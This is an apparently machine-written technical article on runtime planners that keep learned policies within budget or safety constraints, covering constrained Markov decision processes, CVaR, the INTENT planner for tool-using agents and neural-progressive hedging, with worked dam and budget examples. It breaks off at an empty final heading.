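# Runtime planning that keeps a learned policy within its constraints when the transition model is uncertain

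## What is a runtime planner over a learned policy, and why use one?

A runtime planner is an optimiser that works while a system is in operation and can change the system's next action before it takes effect. A learned policy, usually a trained neural network, proposes that action based on what the system observes. Such policies control robots, rebalance portfolios and drive software agents. A policy with a high average score on its task can still overspend a budget or take an action its operator has forbidden, because a plain neural network has no step that checks its output against constraints. The planner adds this check by simulating where the proposed action could lead, then keeps, adjusts or blocks the action.

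Runtime planning and learned policies come from different research traditions. Control engineers plan at runtime using model predictive control, in which the controller plans over the next several time steps, applies the first action, and plans again at the next step. Reinforcement learning produces a policy in advance by trial and error, which leaves little to compute at runtime. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, survey ways to combine the two and find that each is mostly strong where the other is weak.

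*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial analyst who has a language-model agent gather evidence on hundreds of stocks a day and caps the spending on each stock. Web search costs almost nothing but often needs repeating, an official filings database charges a moderate fee and fails on badly worded queries, and a premium data feed can use up most of the budget in one call. Suppose the cap is 10 dollars per stock, a search is free, a filings lookup costs 3 dollars and a premium call costs 6.

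### The decision process and its constrained form

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the evidence gathered so far and the money left), a set of actions (the possible tool calls, or stopping with an answer), and a cost for each step. It also has transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. A transition model is a description of these probabilities, written by an engineer or learned from data, and it can differ from the true probabilities.

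"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For example, if the state omits what the agent has already spent, a policy that reads only the state cannot slow its spending as the budget runs low. One remedy is to add the unspent fraction of the budget to the state. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) test this method, among others, in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

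An ordinary Markov decision process has one quantity to minimise. The constrained version adds side costs, each with its own limit. Ghosh, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Progressive Hedging*, look for the policy that solves, in essentially this notation:

minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ f(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ gₖ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ βₖ, for k = 1, …, K

The main cost is f, which for the analyst's agent is the penalty for a poor answer. If g₁ is the dollars spent at each step, β₁ would be 10. E is the expected value, the average over the runs that the policy and the transition probabilities would produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight.

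Discounting suits a main cost better than it suits a budget. An agent that spends 1 dollar at each of 20 steps has spent 20 dollars, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is only about 8.8, which is under a limit of 10. For money, γ should be 1. Training code often discounts anyway. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming examine train on discounted costs, but they measure the finished policies on undiscounted totals.

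### Four strengths of constraint

The words "at most 10 dollars" can state four different requirements.

The formula above sets a limit **on average over runs**. Suppose the agent spends 5 dollars on half of its stocks and 15 on the other half. The average is (5 + 15) / 2 = 10, so the agent meets the limit exactly, even though it overspends by 50% on half of its stocks. Tetteh and Fleming give a more uneven example, a policy with a cost limit of 25 whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below the limit. To expose such cases, they use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth of these runs, it is 100. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts average limits on the lowest of three safety levels, along with penalties that only encourage compliance.

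A chance constraint requires the limit to hold **with a stated probability**, say in 95 runs out of 100. It doesn't restrict how far the other five may exceed the limit. If 95 runs cost 5 dollars and five cost 1,000, the policy meets the chance constraint but averages almost 55 dollars. Meeting a chance constraint therefore doesn't guarantee meeting an average constraint, and the 5-and-15 policy shows that the reverse isn't guaranteed either. It also matters whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run, because a 1 per cent risk at each of 50 steps, if the steps are independent, gives a 39 per cent risk that something goes wrong during the run. Whole-run constraints are hard to optimise directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common substitute, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps.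 That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so the substitute errs on the side of caution.

A planner can instead require the limit to hold **in every modelled future**. Suppose the transition model allows for three cases, in which the filings database answers at the first, second or third attempt. The lookups then cost 3, 6 or 9 dollars, so a plan to keep trying until the database answers stays under the 10-dollar limit in all three. If the database needs a fourth attempt, the same plan costs 12 dollars and exceeds the limit. The modelled futures don't have to be a short list. In robust control, as Brunke and colleagues explain, engineers assume a bounded set of disturbances and find actions that respect the constraints for every disturbance in the set. A disturbance outside the set could still break the constraints.

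The strongest requirement is that the limit hold **in every real run**, which makes it a hard constraint. A payment gate can enforce the dollar limit this way by refusing any call priced above the remaining balance. The gate needs no forecast, but the posted price must equal the price charged. Few constraints can be enforced this simply. Wachi and colleagues write the general form as a requirement that the total stay within the limit with probability exactly 1, where that probability is calculated from the transition probabilities in the decision process. A proof that rests on a model with no fourth attempt therefore establishes the third kind of limit, and it establishes the fourth kind only if the model includes everything that can happen.

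Hard limits tend to make a system conservative, so stronger constraints are not always better. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision, and considers soft limits adequate where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover.

### Constrained training, and why a limit met there may fail later

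Constrained training tries to build the limits into the policy before deployment. The most common method, a Lagrangian penalty, gives the side cost a weight λ and trains the policy to minimise E[f] + λ(E[g] − β), where f and g now stand for totals over a run. The algorithm raises λ while the average side cost is above the limit β and lowers it when the average falls below β. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses this method, updating the policy quickly and λ slowly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) does not use λ. It uses runs of the current policy to estimate how the reward and the side costs would change for slightly different policies. It then moves to the best policy whose estimated side costs are within the limits and whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. The policies that are close enough form the "trust region",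 whose size is δ.

Their guarantee is approximate. After an update, the expected side cost can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected shift in side cost that the new policy's action causes in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for predicting its size in operation. Tetteh and Fleming point out that Lagrangian training of a neural network does not guarantee that even the average side cost stays within the limit. The Lagrange multiplier also reacts only to the mean, so it penalizes the 5-and-15 policy no more than one whose side cost is always 10. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs had side costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

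Even if training succeeds completely, the policy will operate in a different environment from the one it trained in. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, warn that such a policy may easily break constraints it used to satisfy. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) notes that the causes can be as mundane as wear and tear on the machine or observations that show only part of the state. Both papers train against a range of perturbed environments, which helps with changes that fall within that range. This is a problem for the analyst's agent, because tools appear, disappear and change price from one task to the next. Liu and colleagues argue that retraining a large model often enough to keep up would be prohibitively expensive, especially when training requires paid calls to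 real tools.

Telling the agent its budget is also not enough. When Liu and colleagues told language-model agents their remaining budget after every call, strong models still often overspent through repeated retries and fruitless exploration. More advanced reasoning models kept to the budget better, but by being so cautious that they performed well below what was achievable.

### The runtime loop

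A planner works on the action in hand, with the latest state in front of it. The loop runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state, including what is left of each budget.
2. Feed the state to the policy and take its proposed action.
3. Simulate. The transition model generates one or more scenarios, each a possible course of the uncertain quantities over the next several steps.
4. Correct. If the proposal breaks a constraint in the simulated futures, or leads to a point where every continuation would, change it or send it back.
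5. Execute the resulting action, and only that one; the later steps of the plan were there to test it.
6. Return to the first step with whatever state the environment has actually produced.

Simulation is useful in the loop because a permitted action can still leave no good options. The payment gate above would let the agent spend its last 6 dollars on premium data, even if the answer also required a filings lookup. The agent would stay within budget but have no money left for the lookup, so the analyst would get no answer. The consequences are worse in physical systems, where a car that is still on the road may already be going too fast to stop before hitting a wall.

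Planners differ mainly in how they correct the policy's actions. Ghosh and colleagues train a policy without constraints and let an optimiser revise its actions during execution. In one of their applications, a bike-sharing system, customer demand is uncertain, and a generator trained on historical data produces the demand scenarios. The optimiser imposes the constraints in every sampled scenario and chooses a single next action for all of them, since nobody yet knows which one will occur.

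INTENT, a planner that Liu and colleagues built for tool-using agents, can only accept or reject the calls an agent proposes. It uses a world model, which is a language model trained to predict what a tool call will return, to simulate the rest of the agent's plan as if every call will work. Because some calls may fail, it then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success. A $3 lookup that works three times in four counts as $4, the average amount an agent would spend if it retried until the lookup succeeded. INTENT accepts the proposed call if the agent's remaining budget covers both the call's price and the adjusted total for the simulated plan.

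For example, the analyst's agent has 6 dollars left and proposes the premium call, which the simulated plan follows with a filings lookup. The two cost 9 dollars even at list prices, so INTENT blocks the call and returns the simulated sequence to the agent, which plans again. The agent now proposes the lookup alone, followed by free searches. This plan costs 4 dollars after adjustment, and INTENT accepts it. The lookup then fails, leaving 3 dollars. That would pay for another attempt, but the adjusted cost is still 4 dollars, so the planner rejects it. An operator willing to take the risk can scale the adjusted total down, and a factor of 0.75 would allow the retry. Total spending never exceeds 10 dollars in either case, because the planner accepts no call that costs more than the balance. The forecast affects how well the agent uses the money, not whether it stays within the limit.

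### What the planner needs that the policy did not

A learned policy is useful alongside a planner mainly because it saves the planner work. It has already learned from many runs which actions tend to turn out well, including beyond the few steps the planner can simulate, and it gives the optimiser a sensible place to start. Ghosh and colleagues rely on the policy to generalise to new situations and on the optimiser to enforce the constraints. Combining the two has three requirements of its own.

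The most obvious drawback of a runtime planner is computing time. A trained policy answers almost at once, whereas a planner has to finish its simulation and optimisation before each action is due. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot must also fit state estimation, constraint checks and communication into the same interval. Software agents have looser deadlines but slower models, so Liu and colleagues simulate one continuation per proposal instead of searching a tree of them.

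The constraints must also be explicit. A policy can learn a limit during training from penalties for unwelcome outcomes, but an optimiser needs a function it can evaluate for any simulated state and action. A sum of prices is such a function. Rules about who may do what, and in which order, take more work to express in that form.

The third requirement is a transition model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes not needing one as the main advantage of soft-constraint training, in which the system learns about safety from experience. A planner needs the model to simulate, and its guarantees hold only for the environment the model describes. Reiter and colleagues therefore describe constraint satisfaction as relative to a particular environment model. Ghosh and colleagues recommend their method for problems where formulas approximate the real transitions well and most of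 the uncertainty comes from outside factors that the system's actions hardly affect, such as share prices or customer demand. The analyst's agent only partly meets these conditions. Its price list is exact until a provider changes a price, and if that happens between the check and the charge, even the payment gate lets through a call that the balance does not cover.

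## How does progressive hedging choose one action for many possible futures?

Stochastic programming is the branch of optimisation for decisions that must be made before the facts that determine their outcome are known. A dam operator, for example, has to choose how much water to release today without knowing how much rain will fall next month. The usual approach replaces the unknown quantity with a finite list of scenarios. Each scenario s has a weight pₛ (usually its probability), a cost function fₛ, and a set Cₛ of decisions that satisfy the constraints if that scenario occurs. The aim is to find the decision with the lowest weighted average cost among those that satisfy the constraints in every scenario.

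A runtime planner can use the progressive hedging algorithm to choose its next action. It first has to turn its transition model into scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues do this by writing the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and an outside random quantity, such as customer demand. Each scenario sets the values of that quantity in advance, so finding the best actions for that scenario is an ordinary optimisation problem with no randomness.

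### Scenario trees and nonanticipativity

Each scenario is easy to solve separately, but the solutions can call for different actions. Suppose the best release is 2 units of water if next month is dry and 6 if it is wet. The operator has to choose one amount today without knowing the weather, and neither solution accounts for that uncertainty.

Averaging the two answers can miss the best release. If the costs are (x − 2)² in the dry future and 3(x − 6)² in the wet one, and both are equally likely, the separate answers average to 4, but the best single release is 5 because the same error adds three times as much cost in the wet future. *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar and Wets, 1987; journal version 1991) introduced progressive hedging to address this problem. The paper starts from the common practice of solving a few scenarios and looking for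 a compromise by eye. The scenario weights can be true probabilities or express how much each scenario matters to the planner.

A plan with more than one decision can respond to information as it arrives. If the operator decides again after each of two months, the four scenarios are dry-dry, dry-wet, wet-dry and wet-wet. Today's release must be the same in all four. After a wet first month, only wet-dry and wet-wet are still possible, and the operator can't yet tell which will happen, so the second release must be the same in both. Nonanticipativity is the requirement that the plan take the same action in any two scenarios that have looked the same so far.

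A scenario tree shows which scenarios must share a decision. The root is the present, each branching marks the arrival of new information, and each path from the root to the end of a final branch is a scenario. Scenarios that pass through the same node must share the decision at that node. The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of stages. *Randomized Progressive Hedging methods for Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (Bareilles, Laguel and colleagues, 2020) tests its algorithms on a dam problem with six decision stages and dry or wet weather between them, which gives 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. With 20 stages there would be 524,288.

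Nonanticipativity also makes the problem hard. It links the scenarios through their shared decisions, so a computer can't solve them independently, and the combined problem may be too large to solve directly.

### The three steps

Progressive hedging gives each scenario its own copy of the decision, xₛ, and then draws the copies together. It keeps a running average x̄ and, for each scenario, a multiplier wₛ. For a single decision, each round consists of three steps:

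1. **Solve each scenario with a penalty.** Set xₛ to the x in Cₛ that minimises fₛ(x) + wₛ·x + (r/2)·|x − x̄|².
2. **Average.** Set x̄ = Σₛ pₛ·xₛ.
3. **Update the multipliers.** Add r·(xₛ − x̄) to each wₛ.

The penalty r is a positive number set in advance. The squared term in step 1 discourages answers far from the last average. If a scenario's answer lies above the average, step 3 raises that scenario's multiplier on x, which pushes its next answer down. In a problem with several stages, step 2 takes a separate average at each node of the tree, over the scenarios that pass through it.

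The weight λ in constrained training was a multiplier on exceeding a limit. Here the limits stay inside each scenario problem as the set Cₛ, and the multipliers apply to disagreement between scenarios. Rockafellar and Wets interpret the multipliers' final values as the price of information, meaning what it would be worth to change the decision slightly after learning which scenario had occurred.

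### A dam with two futures

In the dry and wet example, the two futures are equally likely, their costs are (x − 2)² and (x − 6)², and the penalty is 2. Minimizing each cost separately gives x = 2 for the dry future and x = 6 for the wet one, with an average of 4. The dry answer is 2 below the average and the wet answer is 2 above it, so multiplying these differences by the penalty sets the multipliers to −4 and +4.

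In the next round, the dry problem is to minimise (x − 2)² − 4x + (x − 4)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(x − 2) − 4 + 2(x − 4) = 0, so x = 4. The wet problem is to minimise (x − 6)² + 4x + (x − 4)², which also gives x = 4. The two answers agree, so the algorithm stops. A release of 4 is the best single choice, with an average cost of 4.

Now suppose releasing more than 3 units would leave the reservoir below its legal minimum if the month turns out dry. The constraint x ≤ 3 then applies only in the dry future. The operator doesn't know which future is coming, so the release must be at most 3, and the best choice is exactly 3. The algorithm starts as before, because the answer for the dry future alone, 2, already satisfies the constraint.

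| Round | Dry answer | Wet answer | Average | Multipliers after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4, +4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −5, +5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | −5.5, +5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.125 | −5.75, +5.75 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | −6, +6 |

The average gets closer to 3 in every round but never reaches it. After seven rounds it is about 3.008, still above the cap. A planner that runs out of time and executes the average therefore exceeds the cap, even though the cap is a constraint in the model and the dry answer satisfied it in every round.

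Rockafellar and Wets call a plan implementable if it satisfies nonanticipativity and admissible if it respects the constraints of every scenario. For anyone who stops the algorithm early, they offer the average of the scenario solutions, which they describe as "implementable but not necessarily admissible". They consider this acceptable in some cases, such as when the violations are mild or occur only in a few extreme scenarios, but it isn't acceptable for a hard constraint.

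The average is safe if there is only one decision, every scenario has the same limits, and any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed. If the cap applied in the wet future too, both answers would be at most 3 and so would their average. With a budget that covers several steps, the averaged plan can overspend. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars in each of two futures. The plan for the first future spends 2 now and 8 later, and the plan for the second spends 8 now and 2 later. The averaged plan spends 5 now, but the later amounts stay at 8 and 2 because the planner will know by then which future it is in. The plan therefore costs 13 dollars in the first future. A planner that replans after spending the 5 dollars can still cut the later spending, but only if the task can be finished with what is left.

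A planner that may have to stop early therefore needs another way to find a permitted action. Eckstein, Watson and Woodruff (2022), in *Projective Hedging Algorithms for Distributed Optimization under Uncertainty*, run a second process alongside the main algorithm to find one. It takes the first decision from one scenario's answer, imposes it on all the others, and optimises their later decisions again. The decision is usable if every scenario still has a permitted plan. In the dam example, the dry answer of 3 passes this test after one round, while the wet answer of 4 fails. The planner can also use a stricter cap than the real one. With a cap of 2.9, the average falls below 3 after four rounds, but the final decision is slightly worse.

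### When the algorithm converges

The convergence theorem of Rockafellar and Wets gives conditions under which the averages converge to an optimal plan. The list of scenarios must be finite and the problem must be convex, which means that any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed, and its cost is never higher than the same mixture of the two costs. An optimal plan must exist, along with optimal multipliers to support it. The starting multipliers must average to zero under the scenario weights at every node of the tree.

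The condition on the multipliers is easy to overlook. Ghosh and colleagues state the result for arbitrary starting multipliers, although their own algorithm starts them at zero. Bareilles and colleagues call the condition "primordial" and recommend zero as a safe choice. The amounts added in step 3 always average to zero, so the average multiplier never changes. If both multipliers in the dam example start at +2, the algorithm in effect adds 2x to the average cost, and without the cap it settles on a release of 3 instead of 4. The answers still agree perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the output.

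Each round brings the averages and multipliers, taken together, closer to a solution, although the average alone may not change. If the capped example starts with multipliers of zero, as Rockafellar and Wets suggest, the successive averages are 4, 4, 3.75, 3.5 and 3.3125. The average stays at 4 in the first round because that round changes only the multipliers. Rockafellar and Wets also prove that if the costs are linear or quadratic, the constraints are linear, and the optimal plan and multipliers are unique, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. In the table, this distance halves each round. The method still converges when the scenario problems are solved approximately, as long as the solver's tolerance tightens each round.

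The theorem holds for any positive penalty, but the penalty affects how fast the method converges. Rockafellar and Wets expect a low penalty to make the decisions converge faster and the multipliers more slowly, and a high penalty to do the opposite. The immediate agreement in the uncapped example depended on a penalty of 2. After one round, the dry and wet answers would be 3.33 and 4.67 with a penalty of 1, and would overshoot to 4.67 and 3.33 with a penalty of 4.

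The problem formulation in *Solving Stochastic Programming Problems with Risk Measures by Progressive Hedging* (Rockafellar, 2017) also requires the scenario probabilities to be independent of the decisions. Rain meets this requirement because releasing water doesn't change the weather. In the analyst's example, the requirement fails because the agent's wording affects how likely a query to the filings database is to fail. A modeller can get around this by drawing a random number in advance and letting the query's quality determine whether that number counts as a success. However, the outcome then jumps from failure to success as the quality improves, which generally destroys convexity.

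Rockafellar's paper also extends the method from average cost to CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. CVaR is a problem for progressive hedging because which outcomes count as the worst depends on all the scenarios at once, so the objective doesn't split into one piece per scenario. The solution uses the formula

CVaR = min over y of { y + E[max(0, cost − y)] / (1 − α) },

where 1 − α is the fraction of worst outcomes, such as 0.1 for the worst tenth. For the policy that costs 0 in 90 runs and 100 in the other ten, any y from 0 to 100 gives y + (0.1 × (100 − y)) / 0.1 = 100, which is the correct value. For a fixed y, the expression is an ordinary average. Rockafellar therefore treats y as one more decision for today, gives each scenario its own copy, and lets the three steps bring the copies together. The convergence theorem carries over.

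### Non-convex costs and yes/no decisions

Without convexity, the guarantee is much weaker. Rockafellar and Wets show only that if the algorithm converges, and if each round finds a solution that is the best within some fixed distance, then the limit satisfies the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a point can be far from the best plan. They don't prove that the algorithm converges, and they note that convergence may be a big assumption.

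Yes/no decisions, such as whether an agent should make a tool call, are a common case of non-convexity because there is no allowed action halfway between yes and no. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and making the call wastes 1 dollar in the first, while not making it costs 1 dollar in the second. Solved separately, the first future gives no (0) and the second gives yes (1), so the average is one half. With a penalty of 1.5, the multipliers become −0.75 for the first future and +0.75 for the second. The answers stay the same in the next round, and the multipliers grow to −1.5 and +1.5, which is enough to reverse both answers. The reversal brings the multipliers back to −0.75 and +0.75, and both answers flip again. This cycle repeats forever with the average at one half, even though yes and no would be equally good solutions.

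Practitioners still use the algorithm for such problems, with modifications. *Progressive hedging for multi-stage stochastic lot sizing problems with setup carry-over* (2025) considers factories that must decide in which periods to set up a machine for a product. One version of its algorithm replaces the average with a majority vote, which always produces a yes or no. The vote can still choose an action that is infeasible in a minority of scenarios. According to the paper, the most common rule is to stop once the setup decisions agree, even if the remaining quantities have not settled. *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026) applies the method to choosing items for a knapsack, and groups scenarios into clusters. Eckstein and colleagues use a similar technique called bundling. Each subproblem contains several scenarios that share their decisions from the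 start, so the algorithm has fewer disagreements to resolve.

Another response is to use progressive hedging to measure how good a decision is. *Aggregated Column Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) uses a variant, FW-PH, that replaces each scenario's separate points with a convex region built from solutions found so far. This produces a lower bound on the cost of any permitted plan. If the bound is 100 and another method has found a permitted plan with a cost of 105, that plan's cost is at most 5 per cent above the minimum. The bound doesn't supply a permitted action, so the planner still needs another method to find one.

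### Computing time

The scenario problems in step 1 don't depend on one another within a round, so separate processors can solve them at the same time. *Large-Scale Linear Energy System Optimization* (2025), a review, lists the runtimes that Gil and Araya reported in 2016 for an energy problem with 12 scenarios and about 5.1 million variables. Progressive hedging took 39 hours on 2 processor cores and 9 hours on 12, so it ran 4.3 times as fast with six times as many cores.

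Each round of progressive hedging has to wait for the slowest scenario problem, which leaves the other processors idle. Each round also repeats work on scenarios whose answers already agree. *A Block-Activated Decomposition Algorithm for Multi-Stage Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2025) proposes an algorithm that can move on after solving only some of the scenario problems. In one test problem, progressive hedging has to solve 2,000 of them every round.

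Bareilles and colleagues update the plan after solving just one randomly chosen scenario. To imitate uneven workloads, they slowed down four of the 32 scenarios in their dam problem. With seven processor cores working asynchronously, so that none waited for the others, the algorithm solved about four times as many scenario problems as a single-core version in the same time. When the cores waited for one another, it solved only about 1.5 times as many. But the step size that guarantees convergence was so small that it made the asynchronous algorithm slow. A larger step worked well on this problem but could prevent convergence on others.

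The method of Eckstein and colleagues uses a simple formula to prioritize the scenarios most in need of work, with no such cautious step or random choice. They tested it on up to a million scenarios and 2,400 cores, though only in a mode where the processors still wait for each other between rounds. When they cut the number of cores to a fifth, ordinary progressive hedging became about five times slower, while their method slowed down less.

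The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those of a runtime planner. In the tests with 20,000 scenarios, both methods needed about 200 seconds, including start-up, to produce a first usable decision. Smaller problems take less time but can still be too slow. On the laptop that Bareilles and colleagues used, an average scenario problem took 0.02 seconds, so one round of 32 takes about 0.64 seconds on a single core. A planner with a one-second deadline could complete one round, which would give a release of 3.5 in the capped dam example. The same laptop solved the whole 32-scenario problem directly, with all the shared decisions built in, in roughly a second. The direct method is the better choice for so few scenarios, and progressive hedging becomes useful when the combined problem is too large to solve at once.

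## What happens when progressive hedging corrects a learned policy?

Progressive hedging normally starts from the separate solution to each scenario, and its final plan does not account for anything after the last step of the scenario tree. A trained policy can help with both limitations. Neural-progressive hedging, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, starts from the policy's proposal and uses it to guide the early iterations. The policy is trained without constraints, which are imposed through the scenario problems during operation.

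### The algorithm and its blending weight

At each time step, the planner observes the state and samples a set of scenarios. Each scenario fixes the outside random quantities in advance, so the planner can query the policy at the current state, compute the states that would follow, and query the policy at those too. This gives a proposed action a for every node of the scenario tree. The proposals satisfy nonanticipativity automatically, because the policy's input at each node is only the state there, not the rest of the scenario.

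The planner sets its first plan x̄ equal to a and all the multipliers to zero. Each round then solves the penalised scenario problems, averages their answers and updates the multipliers as before. The difference is that the planner mixes the average answer m with the policy's proposal to form the new plan:

x̄ = κ·a + (1 − κ)·m

The multiplier update then uses this blended plan in place of the average.

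The blending weight κ is between 0 and 1. When κ is 1, the plan is the policy's proposal, and when it is 0, the plan is the average of the scenario answers, as in ordinary progressive hedging. The rounds stop when the scenario answers and the plan differ by less than a chosen threshold. The planner then executes the plan's first action, observes the new state and starts again with new scenarios.

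Ghosh and colleagues use two schedules for κ. Their warm start sets κ to 1 in the first round and 0 afterward. The other schedule, which they compare to imitation learning, lowers κ gradually, for example as 1/(1 + i)² in round i. The policy's share is then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, until κ drops to zero at a fixed round, round 20 in their example.

Like ordinary progressive hedging, the method needs scenario probabilities that don't depend on the decisions. *Progressive Hedging in Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Rockafellar, 2019) handles cases where they do, such as advertising that raises demand, by moving the changing probability pₛ(x) into the cost. Each of the S scenarios gets a fixed weight of 1/S, and its cost changes from fₛ(x) to S·pₛ(x)·fₛ(x), which leaves the weighted total unchanged. The new cost is generally not convex, though, so the planner loses the strong convergence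 guarantee.

### Minimising the worst outcomes

The planner can minimise conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of the average cost. At a level α of 0.95, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and at α = 0 it is the average over all of them. Value-at-risk at α = 0.95 is the cost at which the worst 5 per cent begins, and keeping it below a limit is a chance constraint on the cost. Rockafellar points out that value-at-risk is generally not convex and can jump as the decision changes. CVaR is continuous, and it is convex whenever each scenario's cost is convex.

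The neural version uses the same CVaR formula as ordinary progressive hedging, with a separate copy of the extra variable y for each scenario. Each scenario problem becomes:

minimise y + max(0, fₛ(x) − y) / (1 − α) + uₛ·y + (r/2)·(y − ȳ)² + wₛ·x + (r/2)·|x − x̄|²

Here ȳ is the average of the copies from the last round, and uₛ is the multiplier that draws them together. At α = 0.99, dividing by 1 − α multiplies the amount by which a cost exceeds y by 100, and a cost below y adds nothing to that term. The policy proposes no value for y, so the planner averages the copies without blending. At convergence, y usually equals the value-at-risk.

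The effect is easiest to see in the version of the dam example where an error in the wet future costs three times as much. The release with the lowest average cost was 5 units, which costs 9 if the month is dry and 3 if it is wet, for an average of 6. With two equally likely futures and α = 0.5, CVaR is the cost in the worse future. The release that minimizes CVaR is about 4.54 units, which costs about 6.43 in either future. This lowers the worst cost from 9 to 6.43 but raises the average from 6 to 6.43.

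CVaR makes the scenario problems only slightly harder to solve. Rockafellar replaces the max term with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least the cost minus y. A problem with linear costs and constraints then stays linear, apart from the squared penalties that progressive hedging adds.

Neural-progressive hedging minimizes CVaR, the average loss in the worst outcomes, but does not constrain it. Even when minimized, that loss can exceed the amount the operator considers acceptable.

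### What the convergence theorems assume

To prove convergence, Ghosh and colleagues assume that κ reaches zero after a finite number of rounds and stays there. From that round on, their algorithm's updates are the same as in ordinary progressive hedging, so they conclude that its convergence theorem applies.

They also assume a finite list of equally weighted scenarios, a convex and bounded set of permitted decisions in each, and at least one solution to every scenario problem. The costs must be smooth enough that their slopes don't change abruptly, and the penalty r must be large enough. If the costs are also convex, then by their first theorem the plan, the threshold y and the multipliers converge to an optimal solution, and their combined distance from it shrinks in every round.

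For non-convex costs, the paper's second theorem states that if the algorithm converges and the solution for each scenario is locally optimal, the limit is a locally optimal plan. The proof cites Rockafellar and Wets, but their result guarantees only the first-order conditions, which a plan can meet without being locally optimal.

Rockafellar later obtained a stronger result for non-convex problems by shortening the algorithm's multiplier step from r to r − e, where e has to be large enough to make the problem behave like a convex one near the solution. The algorithm then converges if it starts close enough to a solution that meets certain second-order conditions. Neural-progressive hedging takes the full step of r, so this result doesn't automatically cover it.

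### How blending shifts the optimum

Reducing to ordinary progressive hedging when κ reaches zero isn't enough for the original convergence theorem to apply, because the theorem also requires the multipliers to average to zero. Ordinary updates preserve that average. The blended update doesn't, because it compares the scenario answers with a plan that is no longer their average. The multipliers may therefore already have the wrong average when κ reaches zero, and the later rounds can't correct it.

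The dam example shows the error even without the cap. The following calculation uses the updates exactly as printed in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, but it does not appear there. The cost of a release x is (x − 2)² in the dry future and (x − 6)² in the wet one, the penalty r is 2, and the best release is 4. The policy proposes 5, and κ is 1/2 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

In the first round, the dry problem minimises (x − 2)² + (x − 5)², so its solution is 3.5. The wet problem's solution is 5.5, and the average of the two is 4.5. Blending this average equally with the proposal gives a plan of 4.75. The dry solution is 1.25 below this plan and the wet solution is 0.75 above it, so the multipliers become −2.5 and +1.5, with an average of −0.5.

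| Round | κ | Dry answer | Wet answer | Plan | Multipliers | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | −2.5, +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −3.5, +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.125 | 4.625 | 4.375 | −4, +3 | −0.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −4.5, +3.5 | −0.5 |

The algorithm converges to 4.25 instead of 4. Because the multipliers average −0.5, the planner minimises the average cost minus 0.5x, which favours releasing more. The stopping test doesn't detect this error, just as it doesn't detect badly chosen starting multipliers.

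Each blended round changes the average multiplier by r·κ·(m − a). When the proposal a is above the scenario average m, the change is negative and pushes the release up towards the proposal. The paper's own schedules have the same effect. Its warm start gives a release of 4.5, and the gradual schedule that ends at round 20 gives about 4.36.

The error is small here, since a release of 4.25 has an average cost of 4.0625 against a minimum of 4. It also doesn't break any constraints, because once the scenario answers agree, the plan satisfies the constraints in every scenario, even if another plan has a lower average cost.

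Re-centring the multipliers removes the shift. After each blended round, the planner subtracts their average from each one, which turns −2.5 and +1.5 into −2 and +2. The next plans are 4.375 and 4.1875, and the sequence converges to 4. In a problem with several stages, the planner has to re-centre the multipliers separately at every node of the tree. It could also skip blending by setting κ to zero from the first round. It would still benefit from the policy, because the algorithm starts from the policy's proposal.

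However, an operator may want to keep the shift, because a policy that has learned about consequences beyond the scenario tree could be worth following more closely than it would be based on the planner's calculation alone. The planner is then solving a different problem from the one in the theorem, and the policy's weight depends on the penalty and the schedule, which the designer may have chosen only for speed.

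### When blending breaks a limit

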